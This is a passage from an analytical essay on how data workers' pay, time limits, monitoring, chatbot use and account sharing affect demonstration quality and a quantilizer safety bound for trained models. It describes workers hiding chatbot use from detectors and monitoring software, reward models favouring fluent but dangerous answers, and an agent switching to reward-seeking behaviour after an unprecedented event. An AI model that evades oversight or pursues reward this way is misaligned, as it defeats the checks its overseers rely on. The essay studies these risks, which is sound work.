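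Whether pay feels fair also depends on where a person lives. About a fifth of respondents were Filipino, another fifth Bangladeshi and a sixth American, and a rate that is generous in Dhaka can be poor in Chicago. The survey is mild evidence that the labelers were content, but it gives no evidence about how fast they had to work, because none of its statements was about time. Press reports about Kenyan contractors who labeled toxic text for OpenAI don't help settle the question, because they concern a different group.

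### A union's survey of American data workers

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* covers working conditions in much more detail. The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA, 2025), which represents workers at Google's parent company and its contractors, produced it with the campaign group TechEquity. Between April and July 2025, they surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize.

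The researchers found these people through social media and workers' own networks, which probably attracted people with complaints. The union also campaigns for better conditions. The percentages are therefore best read as evidence that certain problems are common among the workers who responded, not as estimates for the whole industry.

Sixty-nine per cent of respondents had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of those felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. Over 60 per cent at least occasionally skipped a task or passed it on because of the time allowed, and 33 per cent did so frequently every week. Skipping may protect quality, because it keeps a worker from doing the task badly.

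Workers who ran over time could go unpaid for some or all of their work. A Telus worker described having five minutes to check a YouTube video that might last three hours, with no pay for any extra minutes. A former worker for Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, said that on some projects a task expired after an hour and the worker earned nothing for it.

Only 14 per cent of respondents found it completely clear what they had to do to stay in good standing. The summary overstates how many were "regularly" given tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Its figure of 87 per cent includes people for whom this happened about once a month. Even so, 46 per cent said it happened several times a week or more.

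The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds of respondents also spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, but only 30 per cent of respondents were paid for this time. Someone on the median wage who waited eight unpaid hours a week on top of the 29 paid ones would effectively earn $11.76 an hour.

The survey is hard to apply to demonstrations because its respondents did many different jobs, including search quality rating, content writing, AI training and internet safety evaluation. The most detailed complaints about time came from people who checked videos, graded essays or tried to provoke a model into misbehaving, so the survey is better evidence about the people who supply ratings than about the people who write answers.

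### Writers on the expert platforms

Journalists have since described several jobs that did involve writing. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers for *You Could Be Next* (2026), a report for The Verge and New York Magazine which beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy* excerpts and 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) carries in Chinese translation. Most of the workers asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. Three of those who worked for Mercor had these experiences:

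| Worker | Job | Time, pay and security |
|---|---|---|
| Katya, first project | Writing prompts, ideal answers and lists of grading criteria | Several hours per task and good pay, but cancelled within days |
| Katya, second project | Rating conversations with a chatbot | Too few tasks, so workers raced one another to claim them |
| Katya, third project | Like the first, but she also had to find requests that made a model fail | The same time for a harder task, and $8 an hour less |
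| Chris | Writing a science fiction script, then a series of other jobs | Long gaps, then deadlines with threats of removal |
| A retail expert | Finding requests that made a model fail | Eight hours per task, cut to five and then to three and a half |

Katya wasn't rushed on her first project, which is the closest match to writing demonstrations. She enjoyed the work and said it felt like having a real job. Her later writing job was harder and paid less. Almost every worker Dzieza interviewed said that as a project went on, the demands grew while the time and pay shrank. Journalists don't pick interviewees at random, but the workers' agreement is striking.

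bianet heard much the same from Victoria, a communications expert on another contract. The client sharply cut the time for each task, and she received no pay for work that ran over. The number of workers on the project meanwhile tripled, and her hours fell from twenty a week to three in total over her last two weeks. The article doesn't specify how much of her work was writing.

Some workers responded to short limits by hiding how long they took. Software called Insightful recorded Chris's working time to the second. He began switching it off while he read a task's instructions, and if he reached the limit he switched it off again and kept working unpaid. The extra time may have kept his answers as good as they would have been under a longer limit, but it also made his recorded times too low. If managers use recorded times to decide how long a task should take, unpaid work makes a tight limit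 look reasonable, and the next limit can be tighter still. Other workers saved time by asking chatbots for help, which the platforms forbid.

Tiredness is another problem. A worker on one project, where professionals invented the paperwork of an imaginary company, recalled working sixteen-hour days for several days in a row. Almost Social's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026) quotes a scene from Dzieza's report in which managers announced new work at 7 pm. Workers asked how long it would last and whether they would be able to sleep. When nobody answered, they exchanged tips for staying awake.

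Some contractors have had a better experience. In El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei*, a school social worker in Florida earns as much from 20 hours a week of writing tasks for Mercor as from 40 hours of helping families. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays over $4 million a day to 30,000 contractors, an average of about $133 each a day. A person with a salary elsewhere can also turn down a badly designed task more easily than someone who needs the money for rent.

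### Projects that end without warning

The retail expert's shrinking time limit could directly affect the quality of her work. A cancelled project affects quality more slowly, because it stops writers from learning the job and the developer from learning about the writers.

Katya had worked for two days when her first project stopped. *The AI Industry Is Secretly Powered by Homeless People* (Vermes) describes a worker with a doctorate who lost her Mercor contract about two weeks after starting. Long projects can also end abruptly. A consultant for Yandex, the Russian search company, told bianet that his team of 30 learned by email that a project he'd worked on for two years was over. He had been there long enough to build trust with his team leaders, and presumably to become good at the work, but the project then lost that experience.

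People who work on a project only briefly also leave little work to audit. If someone writes five demonstrations before a project ends and a reviewer finds nothing wrong with any of them, the 95 per cent upper limit on that person's true rate of bad answers is still 45 per cent. A vendor that brings in hundreds of people for a fortnight also can't get to know them the way InstructGPT's researchers got to know their 40 labelers.

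### How vendors defend their practices

According to Dzieza, the companies say they need monitoring software to record hours accurately and to catch workers who cheat by using AI. Both reasons are sensible, since a vendor that pays by the hour needs to know that people are working, and a customer who pays for a pharmacist's knowledge doesn't want a chatbot's. But neither explains why the time allowed for the same task fell by more than half.

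Mercor has also defended a pay cut on a project that employed about 5,000 people. According to AI Productivity, a website that scorned the explanation, the company said the replacement project offered "steadier task volumes" and let people work more hours. If so, some workers may have preferred it, since many complaints are about not knowing when the next task will come. Steady work at a lower rate might even produce better demonstrations than frantic work at a higher one.

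Several disputes have gone to court. bianet reports that in April 2026 Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid waiting time and invasive monitoring of workers' screens. The settlement doesn't establish that the claims were true. Surge AI faces claims of wage theft. Neither case was about the quality of what people wrote.

### What experiments show about pay and time

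Experiments can separate the effect of pay from everything else about a job, which interviews can't do. Mason and Watts (2009), in *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, ran two on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In one, 611 people put sets of traffic-camera pictures in the order they were taken. The researchers randomly assigned each person to earn nothing extra, or 1, 5 or 10 cents per set. Higher pay led people to sort more sets, but not more accurately. People who earned more also thought the work was worth more, so the higher rates may not have felt generous enough to make them take more care.

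In their other experiment, people looked for hidden words in puzzles. Some earned money for each word they found, and others only for completing a whole puzzle. Those paid per puzzle did better work for less money, so the basis for payment mattered more than the amount.

Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015) tested bonuses for good work on Mechanical Turk in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*. Bonuses improved some kinds of work, including proofreading, and made no difference to others. They concluded that a bonus helps only when trying harder produces a better result. They also found signs that workers treat even ordinary pay as depending on quality, because workers know an employer may reject bad work.

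Time limits can be harmless or even useful. In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* (2016), Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues asked online workers to judge whether a document was relevant to a search query. Workers with a time limit agreed with expert judgements more than workers without one, and did best with 25 to 30 seconds per document. A limit may keep people focused on a quick decision when their attention would otherwise drift.

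None of these experiments asked anyone to write a long answer, so they don't show what happens when a developer cuts a writing task from eight hours to three and a half. Half a minute is enough time to judge a web page, but not to research an unfamiliar legal question. The results do suggest that raising pay alone may not help much, and the puzzles and bonuses suggest that a developer should look at what writers must do to get paid.

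### Why writers aim at what reviewers check

A writer who gets paid only for accepted tasks has a reason to care about whatever might lead a reviewer to reject them. Suppose a task takes an hour and pays $30 if the reviewer accepts it. The answer includes a fact that the writer remembers but hasn't looked up. Let $e$ be the chance that the fact is wrong, $p$ the chance that the reviewer would notice, $L$ what the writer loses if the reviewer rejects the answer, and $C$ the cost of the time it takes to check. A writer who cares only about money will check the fact when

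$$e \times p \times L > C$$

At $30 an hour, spending ten minutes checking a fact costs the writer $5. A rejected answer loses the writer $30. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the fact is wrong and a 20 per cent chance that the reviewer would notice, skipping the check costs 0.1 × 0.2 × $30, or 60 cents, on average, so the writer skips it. Proofreading takes two minutes, which cost $1. If there is an even chance of a typing mistake and reviewers reject 90 per cent of answers that contain one, skipping proofreading would cost $13.50 on average, so the writer proofreads carefully.

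Insecure work can make writers more careful or less. If a rejected answer also gets the writer removed from a project that would have paid another $1,000, the expected loss from an unchecked fact rises to about $20, so it is worth spending $5 of time to check. But fear of removal makes the writer more careful only if reviewers look for factual errors. If they notice one in 50 instead of one in five, the expected loss is about $2 and the writer doesn't check. A strict time limit can also make checking far more expensive. Where a task expires at the limit, as it did on some Outlier projects, ten minutes of research at the end of the hour can cost the writer the whole $30.

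Real people aren't this calculating, and many would look up the fact because they would be ashamed to get it wrong. But the calculation shows what the job rewards, and over thousands of tasks some writers will respond to that incentive. They may not notice they are doing it, since they get feedback about typing mistakes but not about errors that nobody caught.

The reward can also work against writers who know more than their reviewers. A former Outlier worker with business expertise told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a reviewer without that expertise had marked down the worker's answer. Managers often discouraged appeals and advised people to raise their average by doing more good work. An expert in that position learns to write what a non-expert will recognize as correct, which defeats the purpose of hiring experts.

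### How a fluent mistake gets through

Suppose a user asks how to preserve green beans in jars. The writer remembers how a grandparent made jam and gives clear, friendly instructions for boiling the sealed jars in a pot of water. Boiling is safe for most fruit, but green beans aren't acidic enough. The bacterium that causes botulism can survive boiling as spores and then produce its poison in the sealed jar, so beans need the higher temperature of a pressure canner. The writer could have learned this with ten minutes of research.

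The reviewer approves the answer because it follows the prompt, is well organized and has no spelling mistakes. Later the developer asks labelers to rank several model answers to a similar prompt. One answer gives the simple boiling method, and another explains that the user must buy special equipment. Labelers who have five minutes to grade a long answer, as one Outlier worker described, are unlikely to research food safety. They may well prefer the boiling method because it needs only a pot. If they do, the reward model learns to give the dangerous answer a high score.

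Time pressure on raters matters for the safety argument even when the writers have plenty of time. Raters and reviewers who can't check facts will reward whatever looks right. This can concentrate errors among the highest-scoring answers, which is where a quantilizer gives the least protection.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 demonstrations, 100 contain a serious factual error. Half of these are clumsy enough to make a reader suspicious, and the other half are fluent. Reviewers reject 90 per cent of the clumsy errors, 10 per cent of the fluent ones and none of the correct answers. The fluent errors all score in the top tenth, which is the worst case, and the clumsy ones score lower.

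| | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| All demonstrations | 1,000 | 950 |
| Clumsy errors | 50 | 5 |
| Fluent errors | 50 | 45 |
| Share of all answers that are wrong | 10% | 5.3% |
| Share of the top tenth that are wrong | 50% | 47% |

Review nearly halves the overall error rate, but it barely changes the error rate of a quantilizer with $q$ = 0.1, which draws from the tenth of answers that the reward model scores highest. If only a third of the fluent errors reached that top tenth, the quantilizer would be wrong 17 per cent of the time before review and 16 per cent after. The exact figures depend on these assumptions, but review that catches only visible mistakes removes the ones that the reward model would have scored low anyway.

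Now suppose the developer cuts the time allowed. Writers keep proofreading, because reviewers check for that, but they do less research. The number of fluent errors doubles from 50 to 100. After review, the share of wrong demonstrations rises from 5.3 to about 10 per cent, but the acceptance rate only falls from 95 to 94.5 per cent. A manager who watches the acceptance rate would conclude that the shorter limit had saved money without reducing quality.

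To detect the change, the developer would have to sample accepted answers and give someone enough time to check every factual claim in them. A better remedy would be to pay for research as part of the task, by asking writers to name their sources and allowing time for it. In the example, writers would no longer lose $5 by checking, and the reviewer would have sources to check.

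## How much of the demonstration data do the vetted people write themselves?

A writer who doesn't want to lose $5 by looking up a fact can give the whole question to a chatbot. The answer in the dataset then comes from a model, although the developer tested, instructed and paid a person. If the person who passed the tests rents out the account, the developer's tests tell it nothing about whoever is writing the answers. The tests also don't apply to answers that the developer asks a model to write. None of this was much of a concern for InstructGPT, whose labelers finished their demonstrations before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

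### Contractors who use chatbots

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) reports an early measurement, made around 1 June 2023, of chatbot use by crowd workers. The researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk $1 to condense the abstract of a medical paper into about 100 words, and collected 46 different summaries from 44 people. They chose this task partly because it is laborious for a person and easy for a chatbot, so workers may be less tempted to use a chatbot on other tasks.

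The researchers trained a small language model to detect the chatbot's summaries. Its human-written examples were the abstracts and 128 summaries that workers had written for a study published in 2019. Its machine-written examples were 320 summaries that ChatGPT produced from the task's instructions. The model classified 99 per cent of held-out examples correctly, or 97 per cent when the abstract was not in its training data.

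A classifier of this kind gives each text a probability of being machine-written, and the researcher chooses the cutoff for counting it as such. With a cutoff of 50 per cent, 21 of the 46 summaries (46 per cent) counted as machine-written, and with a cutoff of 98 per cent, 15 did (33 per cent). Because the sample is small, the 95 per cent intervals for these estimates are wide, together spanning 20 to 61 per cent.

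The researchers also logged keystrokes. Workers had pasted text into 41 of the summaries, but it was often a piece of the original abstract, so pasting alone is weak evidence that they used a chatbot. The classifier labeled all five of the fully typed summaries as human. Five is too few to give much assurance that it rarely mislabels human writing, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 45 per cent of human summaries would still pass all five about one time in 20. The 13 pasted summaries that shared little text with the abstract are better evidence. The classifier flagged ten of them, and a chatbot is the obvious source of that text.

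By 2025 chatbot use depended heavily on the platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave 250 people a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025 and recorded what they typed and pasted. Fewer than 10 per cent of the people on Prolific appeared to have used a language model for a written answer, compared with more than 80 per cent on Mechanical Turk. Every participant had an approval rate above 98 per cent for past work on their platform, so a high approval rate did not ensure that people wrote their own answers. When the researchers asked a separate Prolific group not to use AI, nobody appeared to use it, but with about 50 people per group the difference may be due to chance. The researchers also could not confirm who had used a model.

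Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025), in *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, found a significant rise in machine-written answers in studies after 2022. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowd workers. Forty-four of the 100 had seen workers use language models. Among those with more than five years' experience, the figure was 60 per cent, which suggests that newer researchers may miss such use. Six of the 44 had left the suspect answers in their data without marking them.

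Experts on a vendor's payroll have different incentives from crowd workers who earn a dollar or two for a survey. The experts have more to lose if they are caught using a chatbot, but their tasks take hours, so a chatbot also saves them more time.

Some screened contractors use AI for work they are meant to do themselves. Mercor's spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company had caught some contractors using AI to critique AI (article carried by Mint, January 2026). For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed three people working on OpenAI projects, some of them through Mercor, and found that vendors had dismissed multiple contractors for using AI. One of the three said that in a group of thousands there were "tons that have been caught". Mercor told Cox that its contracts forbid the practice and that it immediately removes anyone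 it confirms has broken this rule. The contractors in Cox's article mostly rate and review answers, and neither article reports how often people who write demonstrations use AI.

Some trainers start using chatbots for fairly innocent reasons. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* relays New Scientist's interviews with AI trainers, including one who first used a chatbot to check her work against the guidelines because she was terrified of losing her income and wanted to avoid mistakes. She then found it easier to run everything through a model, and she now uses one model to create the scenarios she is supposed to invent and another to make the accompanying files.

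### What a detector can and can't establish

Off-the-shelf detectors did badly in 2023. Veselovsky and colleagues tested GPTZero, a commercial detector, on ten summaries they had made with ChatGPT, and it flagged six. OpenAI's own detector at the time flagged 26 per cent of machine-written texts. The researchers' classifier did much better because they built it for a single task, using answers known to be human-written and machine answers from the most popular chatbot. A developer collecting demonstrations on thousands of subjects has no such human answers for each prompt and doesn't know which chatbot a writer might use.

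Detectors also flag human writing by mistake. Suppose a chatbot wrote 100 of 1,000 demonstrations, and a detector catches 60 per cent of those but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the human ones. It flags 60 machine-written demonstrations and 45 human ones, so 43 per cent of its flags are wrong. A vendor that dismissed people on a single flag would lose many honest writers and still keep 40 of the machine-written demonstrations. *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025) points out that such tools give probabilities rather than definite classifications.

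An internal document that Cox obtained forbids OpenAI's reviewers to use detectors, because they are unreliable. Reviewers look for repetitive words, chatbot-like punctuation and work that arrives too fast, and the document tells them to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". They mustn't tell the suspected person which signs they noticed, since that would make chatbot use easier to hide next time.

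Looking at the whole pattern is sound advice. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026), which tests detection on three surveys with several kinds of AI help, finds that signs of AI use show up across a person's full set of answers as well as in single ones. The arithmetic explains part of the advantage. Take the same detector and accuse a writer only if it flags at least five of their 20 answers:

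| Share of answers the writer takes from a chatbot | Chance of an accusation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| One in ten | 5% |
| All | Over 99.9% |

The rule catches nearly everyone who uses a chatbot for everything, and only about one honest writer in 400 is wrongly accused. But it misses 95 per cent of the people who use one occasionally, perhaps for the questions they find hardest. The calculation also assumes that the flags are independent. The detector may repeatedly flag an honest writer with a formal style, so that writer's risk of being wrongly accused is higher than one in 400.

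Writers can also hide the signs of machine-written text. One of the trainers in HuffPost Greece's article says that only the careless get caught, because anyone who knows the usual signs can tell the chatbot to avoid them. In Dzieza's report, as translated on 凤凰网, the retail expert whose time limit shrank to three and a half hours asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to make a request that they would fail. She then asked another chatbot whether the result sounded machine-written and, if so, had it make the text sound more human.

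### Watching the screen

Monitoring software records how a person works, so checkers don't have to rely on judging the finished text. Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software. Its spokeswoman said in the article Mint carried that this ensures they are working during paid hours and not using AI as a shortcut. A trainer who was promoted to a job catching colleagues told New Scientist, according to HuffPost Greece, that his employer's tool took screenshots at random. He said some people had ChatGPT open in another tab, and others had desktop folders whose names revealed what they were doing.

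A contractor can avoid all this by using a phone or by switching the software off, as the retail expert did before she turned to Copilot. Keystroke logging is harder to evade, because a long answer pasted all at once looks very different from one that someone composed and revised, but a person can still retype a chatbot's answer. Xu and Malkin found that blocking the paste command reduced the use of models on Mechanical Turk but led to worse data.

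The software may also discourage careful work. Insightful, the program that Mercor's contractors described to Dzieza, records everything they do on their computers. If they don't type for several minutes, they see a pop-up question about whether they have been working, and Mercor may deduct time that the program classes as unproductive. A pharmacist who spends ten minutes with a reference book could therefore look less productive than someone retyping a chatbot's answer.

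### Rented and borrowed accounts

Screening a person is little help in judging the data if somebody else uses their account. Outlier bases pay on the usual wages in each worker's country, so an account in Spain or Canada is worth far more than one in Kenya or India. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a market for such accounts on Facebook and WhatsApp.

In one test, a reporter posed as a Spanish resident. A man with a Kenyan phone number asked for the reporter's name, address and phone number and began opening an Outlier account for himself. He connected through a residential proxy, which made his internet traffic appear to come from a home in Spain. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for a photo of an identity document. The man claimed to set up ten working accounts a day.

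In another test, the reporters advertised a European account and offered whoever did the work 40 per cent of the earnings. Six Kenyans discussed the offer. One showed a Canadian account that he said he had used the week before, and said its owner let him keep half the earnings. Another complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

Much of this comes from people who were trying to sell something, and some of the sellers are swindlers. The reporters paid one of them $100 for an account and never received it. We also can't tell from the investigation how much of Outlier's work comes from such accounts, or whether any of it ended up as demonstrations. But it does show how the identity checks can fail. The documents and phone number belong to a real person, while someone else does the work.

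Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass an identity check, that it watches for suspicious behaviour in real time, and that it investigates and closes suspicious accounts. An American student who works for Outlier in Germany said the platform had begun banning significantly more people. Monitoring accounts after sign-up makes sense, because a check at sign-up can't detect someone who takes over the account later.

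The hidden worker may be good at the job. The man with the Canadian account said that accounts survive if the work is good, and he may be right. A more general problem is that sharing turns an audit of each writer into an audit of each account. Suppose four people share an account equally and one of them writes badly half the time. A reviewer who reads 64 of the account's answers and catches 80 per cent of the bad ones will reject about six. If the careless person had written all 64, the reviewer would reject about 26. If the vendor then closes the shared account, it loses three good writers, and the careless one can rent another account.

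### Developers who have models write the answers

A developer can also leave human writers out on purpose. Chalkidis describes how training that once relied on large amounts of human data increasingly uses text from models. The developer prompts a model with written objectives, such as refusing illegal requests, and the model produces answers that follow them, which become training data. For models that reason step by step before answering, developers can produce the reasoning in a similar way, so nobody has to write it by hand. The people who wrote the objectives still influence every answer, but there is no longer a group of writers who might notice a mistake in the objectives and challenge it.

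By August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had published too little about their annotators for outsiders to work out how much of the demonstration data those annotators write themselves. PLLuM's annotators wrote about half of its instruction data.

Vendors still pay experts to write some answers. Dzieza found people writing ideal responses, called golden outputs, and explaining their reasoning in the style of a chatbot thinking aloud. But much of the work is now judging answers. Nieman Lab reports that workers on Outlier and similar platforms draft test prompts and grade models' answers for accuracy and grammar. Many of the people Dzieza interviewed wrote rubrics for grading answers. The Conversations with Tyler episode *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work* discusses why AI developers need rubrics more than raw text. Foody has a commercial interest in that claim, since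 he is chief executive of Mercor, which sells this kind of work, but the claim fits what the workers describe.

Developers want rubrics because most professional work has no automatic test. A computer can run a program to test whether it works, so a model can learn programming by trial and error. An expert's rubric makes similar training possible for financial analysis, because a grader can check the model's attempts against the rubric's criteria and training can reinforce the attempts that pass.

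In the quantilizer argument, an expert who writes a rubric instead of a demonstration contributes to the utility estimate rather than the base distribution. A better estimate may move harmful answers out of the top one per cent. But hiring excellent experts to write rubrics does not reduce the hidden harm in a base distribution that a model wrote.

### What a mixture does to the bound

Let λ be the share of demonstrations that a model wrote, $C_H$ the expected hidden cost of the people's answers and $C_M$ that of the model's. A random draw from the demonstrations is a person's answer with probability 1 − λ and a model's with probability λ, so the expected hidden cost of the mixture is

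$$C = (1-\lambda)\,C_H + \lambda\,C_M$$

and a quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most $C/q$. This assumes that people and models answer the same mix of prompts and that the trained model copies both faithfully.

Suppose a developer has a model write 30 per cent of the demonstrations, filters them, and buys the other 70 per cent from vetted contractors, who secretly paste in a chatbot's answer one time in seven. Then λ is 0.4, though the developer believes it is 0.3. Suppose also that the contractors' own answers do serious harm 100 times in a million (once in 10,000, as in the earlier example), the filtered model answers 20 times in a million, and the pasted answers, which nobody checked, 1,000 times in a million. These rates are invented to show how the formula works.

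| Who wrote the answers | Share of the data | Harmful per million of their answers | Harmful per million of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted people | 60% | 100 | 60 |
| The developer's model, filtered | 30% | 20 | 6 |
| A chatbot, secretly | 10% | 1,000 | 100 |
| Everyone | 100% | | 166 |

The model-written answers together have a $C_M$ of 265 in a million, so the average over all the data is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 265 = 166 in a million. With $q$ = 0.01, the bound is 1.66 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if the vetted people had written everything. The secret answers are a tenth of the data but account for 60 per cent of the harm.

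Stricter hiring can't fix this. Even if the contractors' own answers were never harmful, the other 40 per cent would still contribute 106 harmful answers in a million. The earlier target of at most one harmful answer in 1,000, with $q$ = 0.01, allows only 10 in a million overall. To meet it with λ = 0.4 and faultless people, the model could give at most 25 harmful answers in a million. To confirm that rate by inspection, someone would have to read about 120,000 of the model's answers without finding a harmful one.

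The overall share can also be misleading. If the developer uses the model for every medical question and people for everything else, λ might be 0.4 overall but 1 for medicine, so the contractors' good conduct provides no assurance about medical answers.

Researchers often worry that model-written data will also cause model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output get steadily worse. HuffPost Greece reports that Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham considers this a worst case that probably isn't happening, because even 10 per cent human data is enough to prevent it. Even if he is right, that share offers little reassurance here, because λ is then 0.9 and the bound depends almost entirely on the model.

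### When the model is the better writer

The table also contains the best argument for model-written demonstrations. If the developer caught every pasted answer and replaced it with one from its own filtered model, the rate would fall to 68 in a million, below the 100 in a million from vetted people alone. Adding model-written answers improves the bound whenever $C_M$ is below $C_H$.

This could easily happen in practice. When Meta built Llama 2, it found that its own model's answers were often competitive with its annotators', and models have improved a lot since. A writer with no time to research how to preserve green beans might do better to ask a chatbot, whose answer may well mention the risk of botulism. Xu and Malkin's result on blocked pasting is consistent with some workers writing worse answers without help. Two of the researchers who answered Velutharambath and colleagues' survey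 said that crowdsourced data is often so poor that models may not make it much worse.

Human authorship doesn't guarantee good faith either. A contractor who had worked on models for several companies told Cox that they tried to sabotage the training by choosing between answers at random or picking the worst one, which no AI detector would catch.

The theorem still holds with a model as the base, but we need a different reason to believe that the hidden cost is low. We know from long experience that ordinary people hardly ever do terrible things. We can't assume the same of a model that has already been through reinforcement learning, since the quantilizer was supposed to prevent that kind of unwanted behaviour. A developer has to measure the model's harm instead. Collecting the answers is easier, because a model can respond to 120,000 test prompts in far less time than a contractor, but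 somebody still has to recognize the harmful ones.

Model-written answers also tend to resemble one another. Velutharambath and colleagues report that, of the 44 researchers who had seen workers use models, 14 took close similarity between different workers' answers as a sign of it. If forty contractors consult the same chatbot, they may all repeat its mistakes, and labelers who consult it while ranking answers may reward those mistakes. This makes OpenAI's ban on AI for reviewers, which Cox says extends even to Grammarly, a sensible precaution. Demonstrations written with a model might also carry traits of that model that no reviewer could see in the text.

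Filtering the model's answers to improve them can also weaken the guarantee. Suppose the developer has the model write ten answers to each prompt and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. If the reward model gives harmful answers low scores, this makes the demonstrations safer. But if it gives fluent mistakes high scores, the chosen answers can be up to ten times as harmful as the model's ordinary ones. A quantilizer with $q$ = 0.01 that uses a similar reward model can then multiply the harm by up to 100 again. In the worst case the total factor is 1,000, so a model that did harm once in 10,000 answers before the filter could end up doing it once in ten.

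## Does the trained model inherit its writers' trustworthiness?

A model trained on demonstrations could behave differently from the people who wrote them, even if those people were all careful, had time to check their facts and never used a chatbot. The model will be used in situations that none of the writers dealt with, and in familiar situations it only approximates what they would do.

### What InstructGPT's writers covered

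Customers sent in only 1,430 of the prompts in InstructGPT's SFT training set, and labelers wrote the rest. At the start of the project, Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to write general instructions, each with several worked examples, and made several training prompts from each instruction by sampling different sets of its examples. An error in one example could therefore turn up in several places. An auditor who read every demonstration would also learn less than their number suggests. If they came from 3,000 separate instructions, say, and the auditor found no harm in any, the usual upper limit on the rate of harm would be about one in 1,000, instead of the one in 4,200 for independent demonstrations.

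The demonstrations were short. These lengths, in tokens, cover the training and validation sets together:

| Who wrote the prompt | Median | Average | Three-quarters were no longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelers | 18 | 38 | 41 |
| Customers | 39 | 88 | 88 |

If the 0.9 per cent rate of sensitive prompts held throughout, the set contained about 115 of them, or about three for each of the 40 labelers. Only 0.3 per cent asked for a moral judgement. OpenAI had tested its writers' judgement on sensitive subjects, but the model therefore had few chances to learn it from their demonstrations. Even if all 115 answers were faultless, the upper limit on the writers' rate of harm on sensitive prompts would be 2.6 per cent. Dividing that by a $q$ of 0.01 gives a number above 1, so the quantilizer's bound would rule out nothing.

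All 31,144 prompts used in reinforcement learning came from customers, but only 11 per cent of the demonstrations answered customer prompts. The KL penalty therefore kept the model close to an imitation of the labelers on a kind of prompt that they had seldom answered. Labelers had written some of their own prompts to match uses that customers described when they applied for access, which reduces the mismatch.

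### From single answers to long tasks

During reinforcement learning, each InstructGPT episode consisted of one prompt, one answer of at most about 1,000 tokens, and a score. An agent that uses tools takes a series of actions, each of which changes what it sees next. To fix a fault in a company's billing software, it might read files, run commands, edit code and send a message when it has finished. InstructGPT's demonstrations were written answers, so none of them shows a person doing this. A labeler might be very careful about deleting a file that could belong to someone else, but the demonstrations don't record that care.

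A developer can pay people to demonstrate such work, but it costs much more. At four hours a task, a set as large as InstructGPT's would take about 51,000 hours, or 25 people working for a year. It would also leave more situations uncovered than a set of single answers, because small departures from the demonstrations accumulate. If each action has a 1 per cent chance of taking the agent into a situation unlike any in the demonstrations, the chance of this happening at least once in 200 actions is 87 per cent. Careful writers make part of this problem worse, because they rarely make mistakes and so give few examples of how to correct them.

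### Why a close imitation can still go wrong

More demonstrations would make the model a closer copy of its writers. But in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell argue that even a very close copy may not restrain an agent optimizing a reward.

The trouble starts with the direction in which KL divergence measures distance. The divergence of one distribution, $P$, from another, $Q$, is

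$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_a P(a)\,\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

which is an average over the things that $P$ does. Fine-tuning on demonstrations reduces the divergence of the human from the model, so the model has to give a decent probability to whatever the human does. This puts little pressure on the probabilities of things the human never does, because those terms have a weight of zero. Here is an example with one harmful action:

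| | Probability of the harmful action |
|---|---|
| The human writer | 0 |
| The model that imitates the writer | 0.1% |
| The agent after reinforcement learning | 50% |

The divergence of the human from the model is 0.001 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), so the model imitates the human very closely. The divergence of the agent from the model is 2.8 nats, which a developer might well allow. But the divergence of the agent from the human is infinite, because the agent often does something that the human never does. A quantilizer has a milder form of this problem. With $q$ = 0.01, a quantilizer built on the model could take the harmful action up to 10 per cent of the time, while one built on the human would never take it.

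A better imitator can't set the probability to zero. It has learned from a limited number of the human's actions, so in a new situation it can't rule out everything the human would refuse to do. Cohen and his co-authors work out how much probability such actions would still get from an idealized imitator, which treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about the human and gives shorter programs more weight. Their proof goes roughly as follows.

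1. Take any hypothesis that fits the human's behaviour so far. Alter it so that it predicts the same behaviour until some event that has never happened before, and reward-seeking behaviour from then on.
2. The altered program is longer, but only by the code that describes the event, the reward and a search for a high-scoring plan. If this takes Δ extra bits, the altered program starts with $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original.
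3. Until the event happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data about the human can favour one over the other.
4. When the event does happen, the imitator still gives the reward-seeking behaviour a probability of at least about $2^{-\Delta}$. An agent can switch to that behaviour at a KL cost of about Δ bits.

If Δ were 20 bits, for example, the imitator would give the behaviour a probability of about one in a million, and the agent would incur a penalty of about 14 nats for it. The agent incurs this penalty only once, however long it keeps up the behaviour.

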